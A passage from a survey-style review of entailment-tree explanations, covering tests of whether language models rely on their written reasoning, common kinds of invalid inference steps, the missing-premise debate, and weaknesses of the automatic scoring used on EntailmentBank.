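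In the last group, changing the stated facts changed the answer, but not because the facts supported the new answer. Counting only changed answers would have recorded these cases as reliance on good reasons. The study has no comparison in which TeachMe was deliberately taught irrelevant facts, which would have shown how many answers change anyway.

### Tests on other written reasoning

More systematic tests come from research on language models that write out their reasoning in other forms. In the closest recent study, *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a structure, such as a checklist, and then give a decision. They chose four tasks in which the structure fully determines the decision. For example, a model marks a student's chemistry answer against a list of true-or-false items, each worth a set number of points, and the grade is the total. The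 researchers then changed some entries and prompted the model again. Because they could calculate the new total, they knew exactly which grade a model that relied on the list should give.

They measured how often a decision matched the model's own structure and how often it matched both before and after the edit. Across 12 models, the second rate was roughly 20 percentage points lower on three of the tasks. In fact-checking, the first rate was about 70% and the second was less than 50%. Many decisions that agreed with the stated reasoning therefore did not follow it when it changed.

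Larger models were not consistently better. The strongest models had the smallest gaps on the grading task, where a model has to add up the list to find the grade. Another task asked for the output of a short computer program, which a model could find by writing out each stage of the calculation or directly from the code. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, gave an output that matched its written stages 74% of the time, but its output matched both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. A model that doesn't need its written steps seems more likely to ignore a change to them.

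A model may have good reason to reject an edit that contradicts the question, so Somov and colleagues told two models that someone might have altered the structure and that they should give it priority. This helped in some cases and hurt in others. For one eight-billion-parameter model, the share of decisions that matched both times rose from 52% to 63% in grading but fell from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. So misunderstood instructions are at most part of the explanation.

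Taking the final decision away from the model helped most. When the model only passed its structure to an external tool, which then computed the decision, the gap fell below 3 points in most cases. Entailer should not suffer from the gap at that stage, because its program multiplies the scores and picks the largest without using the network to produce a final answer. A language model that writes a tree and then states its answer in the same response has no such protection. However, the tool does not show how the model filled in the structure, just as Entailer's arithmetic does not explain its scores.

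Somov and colleagues also found that models were generally more likely to follow edits that introduced errors than edits that corrected them. This makes correcting a system's trees a less promising way to repair its answers.

All these tests edit text that the model then reads. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, asked whether this exaggerates how much the model relies on its written steps. They gave small language models lists of facts about invented words and questions that required two to six lookups, such as finding what one thing is related to and then looking that thing up. The model wrote down the result of each lookup. In one test, the researchers edited one of these results in the text. In the other, they left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each word, at the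 place where it had written the result. They took the replacements from a run in which that lookup had a different result, so they knew what the new final answer should be.

For a model with four billion parameters, editing the text produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time, and replacing the activations produced it 76.9% of the time. Inserting the same activations at a random place produced it only 11.3% of the time. This is strong evidence that the model usually used its written steps, and that text edits overstate how often it did. The difference between text edits and activation replacement was largest on the easiest questions, at about 20 points. A model with 1.7 billion parameters relied on its steps less, and its score on the activation test fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six.

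The true rate may lie between the two tests' results. When the original and replacement words differed in length, the researchers had to cut the activations to fit, which could make some replacements fail. Looking up invented words is also much simpler than explaining a science question. The lesson for entailment trees is mainly about method. The rate at which editing a premise changes the answer is better read as an upper limit on how often the system relied on that premise unprompted.

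Other recent measurements vary widely with the definition of faithfulness. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed reasoning at the start of responses from 12 open models and judged 49.7% of the results unfaithful. Most failed because the reasoning and the answer did not support the same conclusion, which concerns consistency more than reliance. Their definition also requires the insertion to change the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer. A model that pointed out the inserted mistake and kept its original conclusion would therefore fail, although its reasoning might be faithful.

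Liu and colleagues got much lower figures with a measure that compares each step with the earlier steps that support it. For a model with 30 billion parameters, between 18% and 26% of the dependence on earlier steps lay outside the stated support. For the final answer alone, the figure was only 3% to 5%. When they gave the model the answer in advance and told it not to mention this, the figure for the final answer rose by two or three points. The rise may be small because the measure does not detect information that the model takes directly from the question.

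A 2023 experiment suggests that Entailer's practice of scoring each premise separately is sound. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary chains of thought with a method that splits a question into smaller ones and answers each without giving the model the original question. Inserting mistakes into the reasoning changed the final answer 33.6% of the time with separate questions and 9.6% of the time with chains of thought. Accuracy was 81.8% with separate questions and 86.0% with chains of thought. The model still generated the final answer after reading all the smaller ones, so the final answer might not have depended on them. Entailer replaces that last stage with multiplication, but nobody has yet inserted mistakes into its premises to test how its network's scores change.

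## How a plausible step can fail to follow

A system can rely on a step whose conclusion does not follow from its premises. Readers easily miss the fault when every sentence is true and on topic. Researchers have looked for such faults in both human-written explanations and model-generated trees. The number they find depends heavily on how they treat steps that leave out a necessary assumption.

### Kinds of failure

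A step has a missing premise if adding an unstated assumption would make it valid. For example, one of EntailmentWriter's trees was meant to explain why moving towards carbon dioxide helps mosquitoes find food. Dalvi and colleagues found that it omitted the fact that mosquitoes eat animal blood. Without that fact, the tree doesn't show why following a gas that animals breathe out would lead mosquitoes to food.

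Some steps only repeat one of their premises. In another EntailmentWriter tree, the hypothesis was that compression waves make objects move in the same direction as the wave. The first conclusion should have been that longitudinal waves are also called compression waves, but the model wrote the hypothesis there and then derived it again in the last step. That last step is deductively valid, since any sentence follows from itself, but it doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true.

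A reversed implication treats "if A, then B" as though it meant "if B, then A". *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test language models for reasoning, gives a simple example: if Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner, and Sam made dinner. It does not follow that Ann had lunch, because Sam might have made dinner anyway. The mistake is harder to spot in an explanation. Entailer generated the explanation that cooking food requires a fire because cooking requires heat and fire can be used to heat things. But an electric stove could also supply the heat. Tafjord and colleagues call this an incorrect abductive inference. Abduction means reasoning from a fact back to something that would explain it, as a doctor does in going from a symptom to a possible disease. It is a good way to find ideas worth testing, but it does not prove them.

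A step that applies a generalisation can fail when it meets an exception. Entailer generated a step with the premises that seeds are often found inside fruits and that a strawberry is a kind of fruit, and the conclusion that seeds are often found inside a strawberry. A strawberry's seeds are on the outside. The same step about a tomato would have had a true conclusion, so a reader cannot detect the error from the form of the step and has to know where a strawberry's seeds are.

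Finally, the premises may be on the right subject without supporting the conclusion. Entailer used two premises, that old leaves begin to fall during fall and that new leaves begin to grow, to infer that new leaves begin to grow during fall. The second premise does not mention a season. EntailmentWriter made a worse mistake on a question about whether a person can see someone in a dark room. Its premises were that someone is in a dark room and that someone is looking into it. It concluded that the onlooker can see the person inside, which contradicts the answer it was supposed to explain. Such steps are easier to accept when the conclusion happens to be true. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models also write out reasoning to justify plausible conclusions that do not follow.

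These kinds are not sharply separated. The strawberry step would be valid if we added the premise that strawberries carry their seeds where most fruits do, and the cooking step would be valid if we added the premise that only fire can heat food. Both premises are false, so it would be misleading to call either step merely incomplete. Anyone who sorts faulty steps into kinds therefore has to judge which added premises are plausible.

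If a step is valid, its conclusion still follows when an unnecessary premise is added. The premises "a suit of armour is made of steel" and "steel is a metal" entail that the armour is made of metal, and adding "steel can rust" does not change that. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025), a study of models that pick premises for logical proofs, counts only missing premises as true failures, because a valid proof is still possible with unnecessary ones.

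A redundant premise can still mislead readers, who may think it is part of the reason for the answer. It also lowers a tree's score in Entailer, which multiplies the scores of all the premises. A redundant premise scored at 0.80 would reduce a proof score of 0.88 to about 0.70, if the step score stayed the same. Under textual entailment, an extra premise can even stop the conclusion from following. In the armour example, a premise that there are leather straps between the steel plates might do this.

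### Human-written explanations translated into logic

In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) checked explanations from three datasets that researchers use as models of good reasoning. WorldTree, which supplied the facts for EntailmentBank's annotators, explains answers to school science questions in about six sentences. QASC explains answers to science questions with two facts that crowdworkers chose from a collection of sentences. In e-SNLI, crowdworkers wrote a sentence or so to explain why one statement follows from another. None of these explanations is a tree, so the researchers tested whether the answer follows from all the sentences together.

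The method has three stages:

1. The annotator sets out the argument. The explanation and any background in the question become premises, and the conclusion is the question with the correct answer filled in.
2. The annotator translates the sentences into first-order logic. Verbs become events with participants. For example, "*x* affects *y*" becomes "there is an event of affecting, which *x* brings about and *y* undergoes".
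3. The annotator decides whether the premises entail the conclusion and assigns the explanation to one of five classes.

Two of the classes are for valid arguments. In a *valid and non-redundant* argument, the conclusion needs every premise. For example, a woman is playing the violin and a violin is an instrument, so she is playing an instrument. A *valid, but redundant* argument has premises that the conclusion does not need. Valentino and colleagues also use this class for arguments whose conclusion repeats a premise.

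The other three classes are for invalid arguments. An argument with a *missing plausible premise* would become valid if someone added a reasonable assumption. A *logical error* means confusing "and" with "or" or "some" with "all", or reversing an implication. For example, one explanation classified chordates as vertebrates because both have a closed circulatory system, but vertebrates are actually one group of chordates. *No discernible argument* means that the annotator can find neither a simple error nor an obvious premise that would make the argument valid. One explanation in this class was that plants require animals for reproduction because plants require seed dispersal and "seeds are probably dispersed by animals".

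| Class | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and non-redundant | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.4% | 20.4% |
| Valid, but redundant | 26.5% | 7.8% | 31.4% | 21.9% |
| Missing plausible premise | 38.8% | 21.6% | 17.6% | 26.0% |
| Logical error | 6.1% | 17.6% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| No discernible argument | 16.3% | 35.3% | 9.8% | 20.5% |
| All valid | 38.8% | 25.5% | 62.7% | 42.3% |
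| All invalid | 61.2% | 74.5% | 37.3% | 57.7% |

The paper's text gives QASC's invalid rate as 62.74%, but its table has 74.51%, which agrees with the figures for the separate classes.

WorldTree's invalid explanations are mostly missing a plausible premise and seldom contain a logical error. Valentino and colleagues link this to WorldTree's harder questions, which need more background knowledge, and to its use of writers who were not crowdworkers and whose work was easier to check. They suggest that QASC's limit of two facts left many explanations too short to make the argument. e-SNLI's high rate of valid explanations is less impressive because half of them were redundant, often repeating what the annotator was supposed to explain.

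These percentages are rough. The paper reports a sample of 100 explanations per dataset, but the percentages fit counts out of 49, 51 and 51. With samples of about 50, chance could move each dataset's invalid rate by about 13 points in either direction. Two researchers in the field labelled the explanations, with only 20 from each dataset labelled by both. On those, they chose the same class for 70% of the WorldTree and QASC explanations and 75% of the e-SNLI ones. The paper does not report how often they disagreed about validity itself and how often only about the type of fault.

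The annotators also looked for questions with more than one plausible answer whose explanation gives no reason to prefer the correct one. They found this in 27% of the WorldTree sample and 49% of the QASC sample. For example, the answer choices for the question about what plants require for reproduction also include energy, nutrients and sunlight. Such an explanation can be valid without showing why its answer is better than the others, which is a problem for any system that chooses among answers by comparing arguments.

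### The bean-plant example

Valentino and colleagues work through one WorldTree question in detail. A group of students is studying bean plants, and changes in the environment affect all of the listed traits except one. The options are leaf colour, seed type, bean production and plant height, and the correct answer is seed type. In slightly shorter form, the six sentences of the explanation are:

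- A plant inherits its seed type.
- Inherited characteristics are the opposite of learned or acquired ones.
- The environment of an organism affects its acquired characteristics.
- Plants are organisms.
- Bean plants are plants.
- "Trait" means the same as "characteristic".

Most readers would accept this. To see where it fails, write *s* for the seed type of a bean plant and leave out the parts of the formulas that deal with plants, organisms and events. The first two sentences establish that seed type is not acquired:

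¬Acquired(*s*)

The third sentence, taken at its word, covers everything that is acquired:

∀*w* (Acquired(*w*) → AffectedByEnvironment(*w*))

This formula gives no information about characteristics that are *not* acquired, so the environment might affect seed type as well. The argument needs the implication to run the other way:

∀*w* (AffectedByEnvironment(*w*) → Acquired(*w*))

In words, the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics. Valentino and colleagues think this is a fair reading, since everyday generalisations are often vague about the direction of an implication. It now follows that the environment does not affect seed type:

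¬AffectedByEnvironment(*s*)

The question, however, asks about *changes* in the environment. A further premise has to connect the two:

∀*w* (AffectedByChange(*w*) → AffectedByEnvironment(*w*))

With this premise, the conclusion ¬AffectedByChange(*s*) follows. Valentino and colleagues treat the first repair as interpretation and the second as an addition, so they class the explanation as missing a plausible premise. A stricter annotator could have stopped at the third sentence and called it a logical error, since that class includes reversed implications. Choices like this may explain some of the disagreement between the two annotators.

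The repairs make the argument valid, but they also make one of its premises doubtful. The question treats plant height as a trait affected by changes in the environment. On the repaired reading, height must therefore be acquired and cannot be inherited, yet tall plants tend to have tall offspring.

### Errors in generated trees

Generated trees contain the same kinds of fault. Dalvi and colleagues examined 100 steps from EntailmentWriter trees that did not fully match the gold tree. They judged 30% of the steps correct and another 13% nearly correct. They sorted the failures into three groups:

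| Failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The conclusion does not follow from the premises | 47% |
| The conclusion repeats a premise | 41% |
| The conclusion is correct but irrelevant, or differs from the gold tree | 12% |

Only the steps in the first group are clearly invalid. In these steps, the model used information that appeared elsewhere in its input but not in the step's premises. Many of them therefore seem to be missing a premise, and a better choice of premises might have fixed them. Dalvi and colleagues suspect that the repetitions come from the training data, where intermediate conclusions share many words with their premises.

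Dalvi and colleagues count repetition as a failed step in one analysis but as part of a valid tree in another. In the second analysis, a version of EntailmentWriter wrote trees from the question and answer, without supporting facts. They judged about 35% of a sample of these trees valid and informative, and described about a quarter of the rest as valid but largely repeating the question and answer.

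Tafjord and colleagues' analysis of 51 wrong answers from Entailer also mixes invalid steps with steps that are valid but empty. They attributed a third of the errors to false beliefs. In one case, Entailer produced an argument that desert plants grow closer together because a shortage of water forces them to. The conclusion follows, but the premise about the effect of water shortage is false.

The reasoning errors, 47% of the total, break down as follows, as shares of all 51 questions:

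- Near-repetitions of the hypothesis made up 20%.
- Basic errors, such as the one about new leaves in the fall, made up 10%.
- Reversed implications, such as the one about cooking and fire, made up 9%.
- Generalisations with exceptions, such as the one about strawberries, made up 8%.

Each of the last three groups contains only four or five questions, so their order means little. If a premise nearly repeats the hypothesis and has the same meaning, the step is valid, and the fault is that the premise is as doubtful as the answer. If such steps are counted as valid, steps that fail to follow caused little more than a quarter of the errors.

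Neither analysis estimates how often generated steps are invalid, because Dalvi and colleagues left out trees that matched the gold tree perfectly, and Tafjord and colleagues left out every question that Entailer got right. Both systems are also several years old. The list of faults is still useful, because a check that looks only for false sentences would miss most of them.

### Is a step with a missing premise invalid?

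Valentino and colleagues count an argument with a missing plausible premise as invalid. Counting these arguments as good would raise the share of good arguments from 39% to 78% in the WorldTree sample, from 25% to 47% in the QASC sample, and from 42% to 68% on average. The claim that most human-written explanations are invalid therefore depends on whether a reader may supply missing plausible premises.

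On the strict view, a step that needs an unstated premise is invalid as written, because a tree is meant to show each inference and a reader cannot check a premise that is missing. If the tree states that whatever is made of a conducting material conducts, a reader may think of the leather straps and question the premise.

Research on political language gives another reason for strictness. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) describes a study of Italian campaign slogans that hinted at doubtful claims, such as that the left would open the borders. Voters mostly did not challenge the hints, but they objected at once to versions that stated the claims outright.

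On the charitable view, all explanations leave shared knowledge unstated, and a good reader supplies it. Pastor and Oostdijk also accept that stating a premise everyone already agrees on only slows the discussion. Jacquette (1996), in *Charity and the Reiteration Problem for Enthymemes*, argues that it is pointless to call an incomplete argument invalid because of its gaps, and that critics should first reconstruct it as the most compelling valid argument its author might have intended. Valentino and colleagues themselves attribute the missing premises to people's habit of taking world knowledge for granted.

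It is also hard to say when a strict reader should stop asking for premises. *The Problem of Missing Premises*, a chapter on the theory of argument, tries to make a short passage about the history of common sense deductively valid. The passage has only two simple inferences, but it soon needs seven or more extra premises.

The chapter therefore separates missing premises from other assumptions. Al is older than Bill, and Bill is older than Charlie, so Al is older than Charlie. One logic textbook says this argument omits the premise that "older than" is transitive. The chapter replies that the argument is already deductively valid and, like the inference about Greg's cousin, needs the extra premise only for a formal proof. The argument also assumes that "Al" names the same person throughout, but nobody would list that as a premise. A strict reader of entailment trees should likewise ask only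 for premises without which the conclusion could be false.

A different essay with a nearly identical title, *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, objects that there may be no missing premise to add, because people who reason in ways that are not logically compelling are not aware of having left anything out. If a system likewise moved straight from "made of metal" and "metals conduct electricity" to its conclusion, adding a general principle to the tree would improve the argument but make the tree a less faithful record of what the system did.

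### Why charity needs a limit

The charitable view has a serious weakness, because some added premise can rescue any step at all. Take the premises *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ and the conclusion *c*, and add the statement that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion:

*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, (*p*₁ ∧ … ∧ *p*ₙ) → *c* ⊢ *c*

Adding the premise "if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true" makes any argument valid. Jacquette illustrates this with "Roses are red, so violets are blue", which becomes valid with the premise "if roses are red, then violets are blue". A reader who accepted such additions would never find an invalid step.

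Even if every added premise must be true, a bad step can still be made valid by adding the conditional "if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true". In standard logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so the added conditional is true whenever the conclusion is, and conclusions in a tree for a correct answer usually are. For example, "metals conduct heat" could support "a suit of armour conducts electricity" with the help of a true conditional that doesn't explain how the two facts are connected.

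Finding a connecting premise is thus poor evidence that the original step was good, and language models now find such premises on request. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, ask a model for two chains of reasoning from the same premise, one leading to a claim and the other to something that contradicts the claim or leaves it open. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026) goes further and gives the model the correct relation between premise and claim before the model writes the missing premise. Both are reasonable ways to repair an argument automatically, but they do not show that the original argument was sound.

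The rules of a textual entailment competition, NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), allow readers to combine a text with background knowledge only if that knowledge alone does not entail the hypothesis. This prevents someone from adding the conclusion itself as a premise. It does not exclude the conditional about roses and violets, because that conditional alone does not establish that violets are blue. The rule works only if readers also know the added premise independently of the conclusion.

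Another approach is to require a general premise. *Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?* (2010) reports that the philosopher David Hitchcock prefers a generalisation of the conditional to the conditional itself. For the original armour step, the generalisation is that whatever is made of a conducting material conducts electricity, which is plausible, although it has exceptions. For the faulty step about heat, the generalisation is that whatever is made of a material that conducts heat conducts electricity. Diamond is a counterexample, since it conducts heat very well and electricity hardly at all. Generalising turns an empty addition into a testable claim and distinguishes the original armour step from the faulty one.

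*The Problem of Missing Premises* objects that a sweeping generalisation may commit people to far more than they argued and is easier to attack than the original inference. Jacquette also thinks some arguments need the bare conditional. He therefore allows it but ranks it as the least charitable reconstruction, to be used only when there are independent reasons to reject every other one.

Whether a step follows also depends on what readers are assumed to know. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, would allow knowledge of the calendar, basic geometry and stable, widely available facts, such as that Baghdad is in Iraq. They found that an early entailment dataset had no consistent policy. Its annotators expected readers to know that BSE stands for bovine spongiform encephalopathy, but not that "Teen Spirit" refers to Nirvana's song "Smells Like Teen Spirit".

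If entailment depends on the reader, as Korman and colleagues conclude, the makers of a dataset have to decide which readers they mean. EntailmentBank does this informally with its rule about what a young child would need to know. Under that rule, the bean-plant explanation should at least say that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics, because a child is unlikely to know this already.

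The most workable policy is to add the missing premise to the tree as a new leaf. The premise should be general, and the intended readers should accept it without first accepting the conclusion. The step is then valid, and anyone who doubts it can challenge the new leaf. Adding premises still requires judgement. Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators had to identify a recognised pattern of argument in a tweet, such as an appeal to authority, and then add enough premises for the conclusion to follow logically. On a two-way labelling of the tweets, their agreement was only 0.516, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. School science should be less contentious than tweets about immigration and COVID-19, but its annotators also have to decide which premises are too obvious to state. One reason to let people give graded answers is that some of these decisions are close, and a choice between "valid" and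 "invalid" hides how close they are.

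## Comparing a generated tree with a reference tree

Judging every step by hand is slow, so most papers on generating entailment trees use a program that scores each tree by how closely it matches the gold tree. The program does not check whether any conclusion follows from its premises. This method relies on the gold tree being the only valid tree that a system could have built from the same sentences.

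### The three task settings

Dalvi and colleagues set three tasks of increasing difficulty. In each, the system receives a question, its answer and the hypothesis, and has to derive the hypothesis from a supply of sentences:

- In the *no-distractor* setting, the supply is exactly the leaves of the gold tree.
- In the *distractor* setting, it also contains 15 to 20 irrelevant sentences.
- In the *full-corpus* setting, the system has to find the leaves in a collection of about 12,000 sentences.

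Dalvi and colleagues argue that another valid tree is unlikely in the first two settings because they supply so few sentences. In the full-corpus setting, a system might find other sentences with the same content as the gold leaves, so for each question they removed the few that resembled those leaves.

The EntailmentWriter model could not process the whole corpus, so a retrieval program first chose 25 sentences for it. On average, these included only 66% of the gold leaves. Many of the model's full-corpus trees therefore could not match the gold tree, because its input lacked some of the leaves they needed.

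### How the program scores a tree

The leaves are easy to compare because both trees take them from the same supply. Intermediate conclusions are new sentences, so the program first has to work out which gold conclusion each generated one corresponds to. It collects all the leaves beneath each conclusion, at any depth, and compares these sets by their Jaccard similarity. For two sets *A* and *B*, this is the number of leaves in both divided by the number in at least one:

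*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The program aligns each generated conclusion with the gold conclusion that has the highest similarity, or with a blank if no gold conclusion shares a leaf with it. *SEER* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a generated tree about sunlight in the northern hemisphere, whose last conclusion rests on four leaves. The gold tree's intermediate conclusion rests on two of them, so the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. The gold root rests on the same two leaves and one outside the four, so the similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. The program therefore aligns the generated conclusion with the gold intermediate conclusion.

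It then calculates four scores:

1. *Leaves*: whether the tree uses the same leaves as the gold tree.
2. *Steps*: whether each step has exactly the same premises as the gold step it is aligned with. The wording of the conclusion does not matter here.
3. *Intermediates*: whether each conclusion is similar enough in wording to the gold conclusion it is aligned with. The program measures this with BLEURT, a neural network trained to rate how alike two sentences are, and accepts any score above 0.28.
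4. *Overall*: 1 if the leaves, steps and intermediates are all correct, and 0 if anything is wrong.

The first three are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the generated tree's items that are correct) with recall (the share of the gold tree's items that the generated tree contains):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The order in which a tree lists its premises makes no difference to any of the scores.

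### Valid trees that score zero for their steps

Dalvi and colleagues give an example in which the gold tree derives the hypothesis from three sentences at once, and the generated tree does so in two valid steps:

- Gold tree: *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ → hypothesis
- Generated tree: *s*₁, *s*₂ → *c*, then *c*, *s*₃ → hypothesis

The leaves are identical, so the leaf score is 100%. The gold tree has only one conclusion, so the program aligns both generated conclusions with it. Neither generated step has all three premises *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, so the step score and the overall score are both 0%. The generated tree is arguably better, since EntailmentBank's annotators were supposed to make only one inference in each step.

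*RLET* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 26% of the gold trees in the test set contain steps with more than two premises. The RLET system always combines two sentences at a time, so it fails to match any of those trees, even when its reasoning is sound.

A tree can also lose marks for combining the right sentences in a different order. The armour tree first infers that the armour is made of metal. It could equally well first infer that steel conducts electricity, since steel is a metal and metals conduct electricity, and then that the armour does too, since it is made of steel. "Steel conducts electricity" shares one of three leaves with "a suit of armour is made of metal" but two of three with the root, so the program aligns it with the root and compares its wording with a sentence about armour. Neither step in the reordered tree has the same premises as a gold step, so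 the step score is again 0%.

Dalvi and colleagues found a real example of this in a tree about why chocolate changes shape when it melts. The generated tree was valid and used all the right leaves, but it scored 0% for its steps.

### How often the program rejects a good tree

These were EntailmentWriter's scores on the 340 test questions in 2021:

| Setting | Leaves (F1) | Steps (F1) | Intermediates (F1) | Perfect trees |
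|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-distractor | 99.0% | 51.5% | 71.2% | 35.3% |
| Distractor | 89.1% | 41.4% | 66.2% | 25.6% |
| Full-corpus | 39.9% | 7.4% | 35.9% | 2.9% |

In the distractor setting, gold trees with a single step account for 69 of the 87 perfect scores but only a quarter of the questions. For a tree that small, the task is little more than picking the right leaves. The model matched three of the 169 gold trees with three or more steps. Larger trees are harder to write, but a system can also differ from the gold tree in more ways without making a mistake.

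To find out how many good trees the program was rejecting, Dalvi and colleagues had people judge 50 randomly chosen trees from the no-distractor setting. The judges accepted 58% of them, while the program had accepted about 36% of all the trees in that setting (the paper's text gives 35.6% and its table 35.3%). With only 50 trees, the 58% could be off by about 14 points in either direction, but even the low end, about 44%, is well above the program's figure.

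The result is evidence against the argument that valid alternatives are rare when a system has few sentences to work with. In the no-distractor setting, the system has only the gold leaves, so valid alternatives should be rarest there. But people accepted about a third of the trees that the program rejected, assuming they accepted every tree that it accepted.

A limited set of sentences can still be arranged into many trees. An average gold tree has between four and five leaves. Four sentences can form 26 trees that use each sentence once, and five can form 236. Most of these would make no sense, but good ones are not necessarily rare. The armour tree's three leaves have four possible arrangements: one for each pair that could come first, and one that combines all three at once. Only the arrangement that starts with "a suit of armour is made of steel" and "metals conduct electricity" fails,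 because nothing useful follows from that pair. The other three reach the hypothesis by reasonable steps, but the program accepts only one of them.

Part of the gap between people and the program could come from wording instead. In a check on 300 hand-scored pairs of sentences, BLEURT recognised 88% of the good matches, so it can fail a correct conclusion that is phrased unusually. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by asking only whether a tree's structure allowed valid reasoning, and the gap remained. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), who built a system called METGEN, found gaps of their own when people judged trees for 100 questions:

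| Source | Setting | What people judged | Accepted by people | Accepted by the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | No-distractor | whole tree | 58% | about 36% |
| Liu and colleagues, RLET | No-distractor | structure only | 76% | 48% |
| Liu and colleagues, EntailmentWriter | No-distractor | structure only | 70% | 44% |
| Hong and colleagues | No-distractor | whole tree | 53% | 36% |
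| Hong and colleagues | Distractor | whole tree | 39% | 27% |

Chen and colleagues found a smaller problem when they examined 50 of SEER's trees that the program had rejected in the distractor setting. They judged only five valid. They also classed about four as errors for combining the right leaves in the wrong order, but some of these might have been acceptable too, as the armour tree shows.

The program probably underestimates how many trees are valid, though by how much depends on the system and the setting. The human judges may have missed some faulty steps, but for the program's figure to be right in Dalvi and colleagues' sample, the judges would have to have wrongly accepted about 11 of the 29 trees they approved.

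### Invalid trees that score full marks

The program can also score a tree too high. If a gold tree contains a weak step, a generated tree that copies the step loses no points for it. EntailmentBank's step about sodium chloride, for example, follows only on a charitable reading.

The program may even penalise a system for repairing a gold tree. Suppose a system adds to the armour tree the missing premise that anything made of a conducting material conducts. The resulting tree has four leaves, three of which are in the gold tree, so its leaf score falls to 86%. Its upper step has an extra premise, so its step score falls to 50%. Its overall score is zero, even though the added premise makes the upper step deductively valid.

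A generated conclusion can also resemble the gold one in wording and mean something different. Here is a constructed example, with this gold tree:

- The northern hemisphere is warmer in June than in December. (hypothesis)
  - The northern hemisphere receives more direct sunlight in June than in December. (intermediate conclusion)
    - A hemisphere receives more direct sunlight when it tilts towards the Sun than when it tilts away. (leaf)
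    - The northern hemisphere tilts towards the Sun in June and away from it in December. (leaf)
  - A place is warmer when it receives more direct sunlight. (leaf)

Suppose a system generates the same tree but writes "*less* direct sunlight" in the intermediate conclusion. That conclusion contradicts the premises of the lower step, and the upper step infers warmth from less direct sunlight. The leaves and the premises of each step still match the gold tree, so the leaf and step scores are both 100%. The intermediate conclusion differs from the gold one by a single word, and if their BLEURT score is above 0.28, the tree gets a perfect score on every measure even though neither step follows.

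BLEURT may or may not accept this particular pair, but it does accept some bad matches. In the check on 300 pairs, it accepted one in five of the pairs that people had judged not to match. The threshold of 0.28 is also low. Chen and colleagues require a score above 1 when they use BLEURT to detect that SEER has derived the hypothesis and should stop. Dalvi and colleagues chose 0.28 using some of their hand-labelled pairs and got an F1 score of 89% on the rest, so it is a reasonable compromise for scoring thousands of sentences, but it gives much less assurance that any one conclusion is right.

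Another weakness of the intermediate score is that it counts the root as an intermediate conclusion. The root is the hypothesis, which the system is given in these tasks and only has to copy. Hong and colleagues show a tree with an invalid step that still has an intermediate score of 100%, partly for this reason and partly because the score does not penalise duplicate conclusions.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests how much copying the hypothesis as the root raises a tree's scores. They gave RLET the question without the hypothesis, so it had to write the final conclusion itself. In the no-distractor setting, the structure of the trees was nearly as good as before, with the share that had every step correct falling from 40.7% to 38.5%. The share with every intermediate correct fell more, from 36.3% to 23.5%, and the share of perfect trees fell from 34.8% to 22.9%. Errors in the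 model's own wording probably account for some of the drop.

### Scores since 2021

Later systems raised the scores, mainly in the full-corpus setting at first. Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner*, had their system, IRGR, search the corpus again before each step and use what it had already concluded to guide the search. NLProofS, another system from 2022, made its largest gain in the distractor setting by using a verifier to choose among possible steps. Chen and colleagues trained SEER by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out steps and receives rewards for good ones. The table gives the share of perfect trees:

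| System | Year | No-distractor | Distractor | Full-corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter | 2021 | 35.3% | 25.6% | 2.9% |
| IRGR | 2022 | 32.4% | 21.8% | 11.5% |
| NLProofS | 2022 | 38.9% | 33.3% | 6.9% |
| SEER | 2024 | 40.6% | 34.7% | 12.9% |

SEER beat the best earlier system in each setting by 1.0 to 1.7 points, or three to six of the 340 test trees. Differences this small mean little, since even a single system's scores vary between papers. A smaller version of EntailmentWriter gets 20.9% in the distractor setting according to Dalvi and colleagues and 23.2% according to Chen and colleagues. Hong and colleagues also found a bug in the official scoring code, so scores computed with different versions of the code may not be comparable.

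The full-corpus scores are low partly because retrieval misses some gold leaves. In 58% of the full-corpus errors that Chen and colleagues examined, the 25 retrieved sentences did not include all the gold leaves, so no system could have reproduced the gold tree from them.

Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in this setting with three prompting methods. Between 10.5% and 11.0% of its trees were perfect, compared with 12.9% of SEER's, although SEER is built on a far smaller model. But SEER had trained on more than a thousand of the annotators' trees, while GPT-4 had seen only a few examples in its prompt. A model that has learned how the annotators divide up an argument will match their trees more often, even if another model's trees are just as valid.

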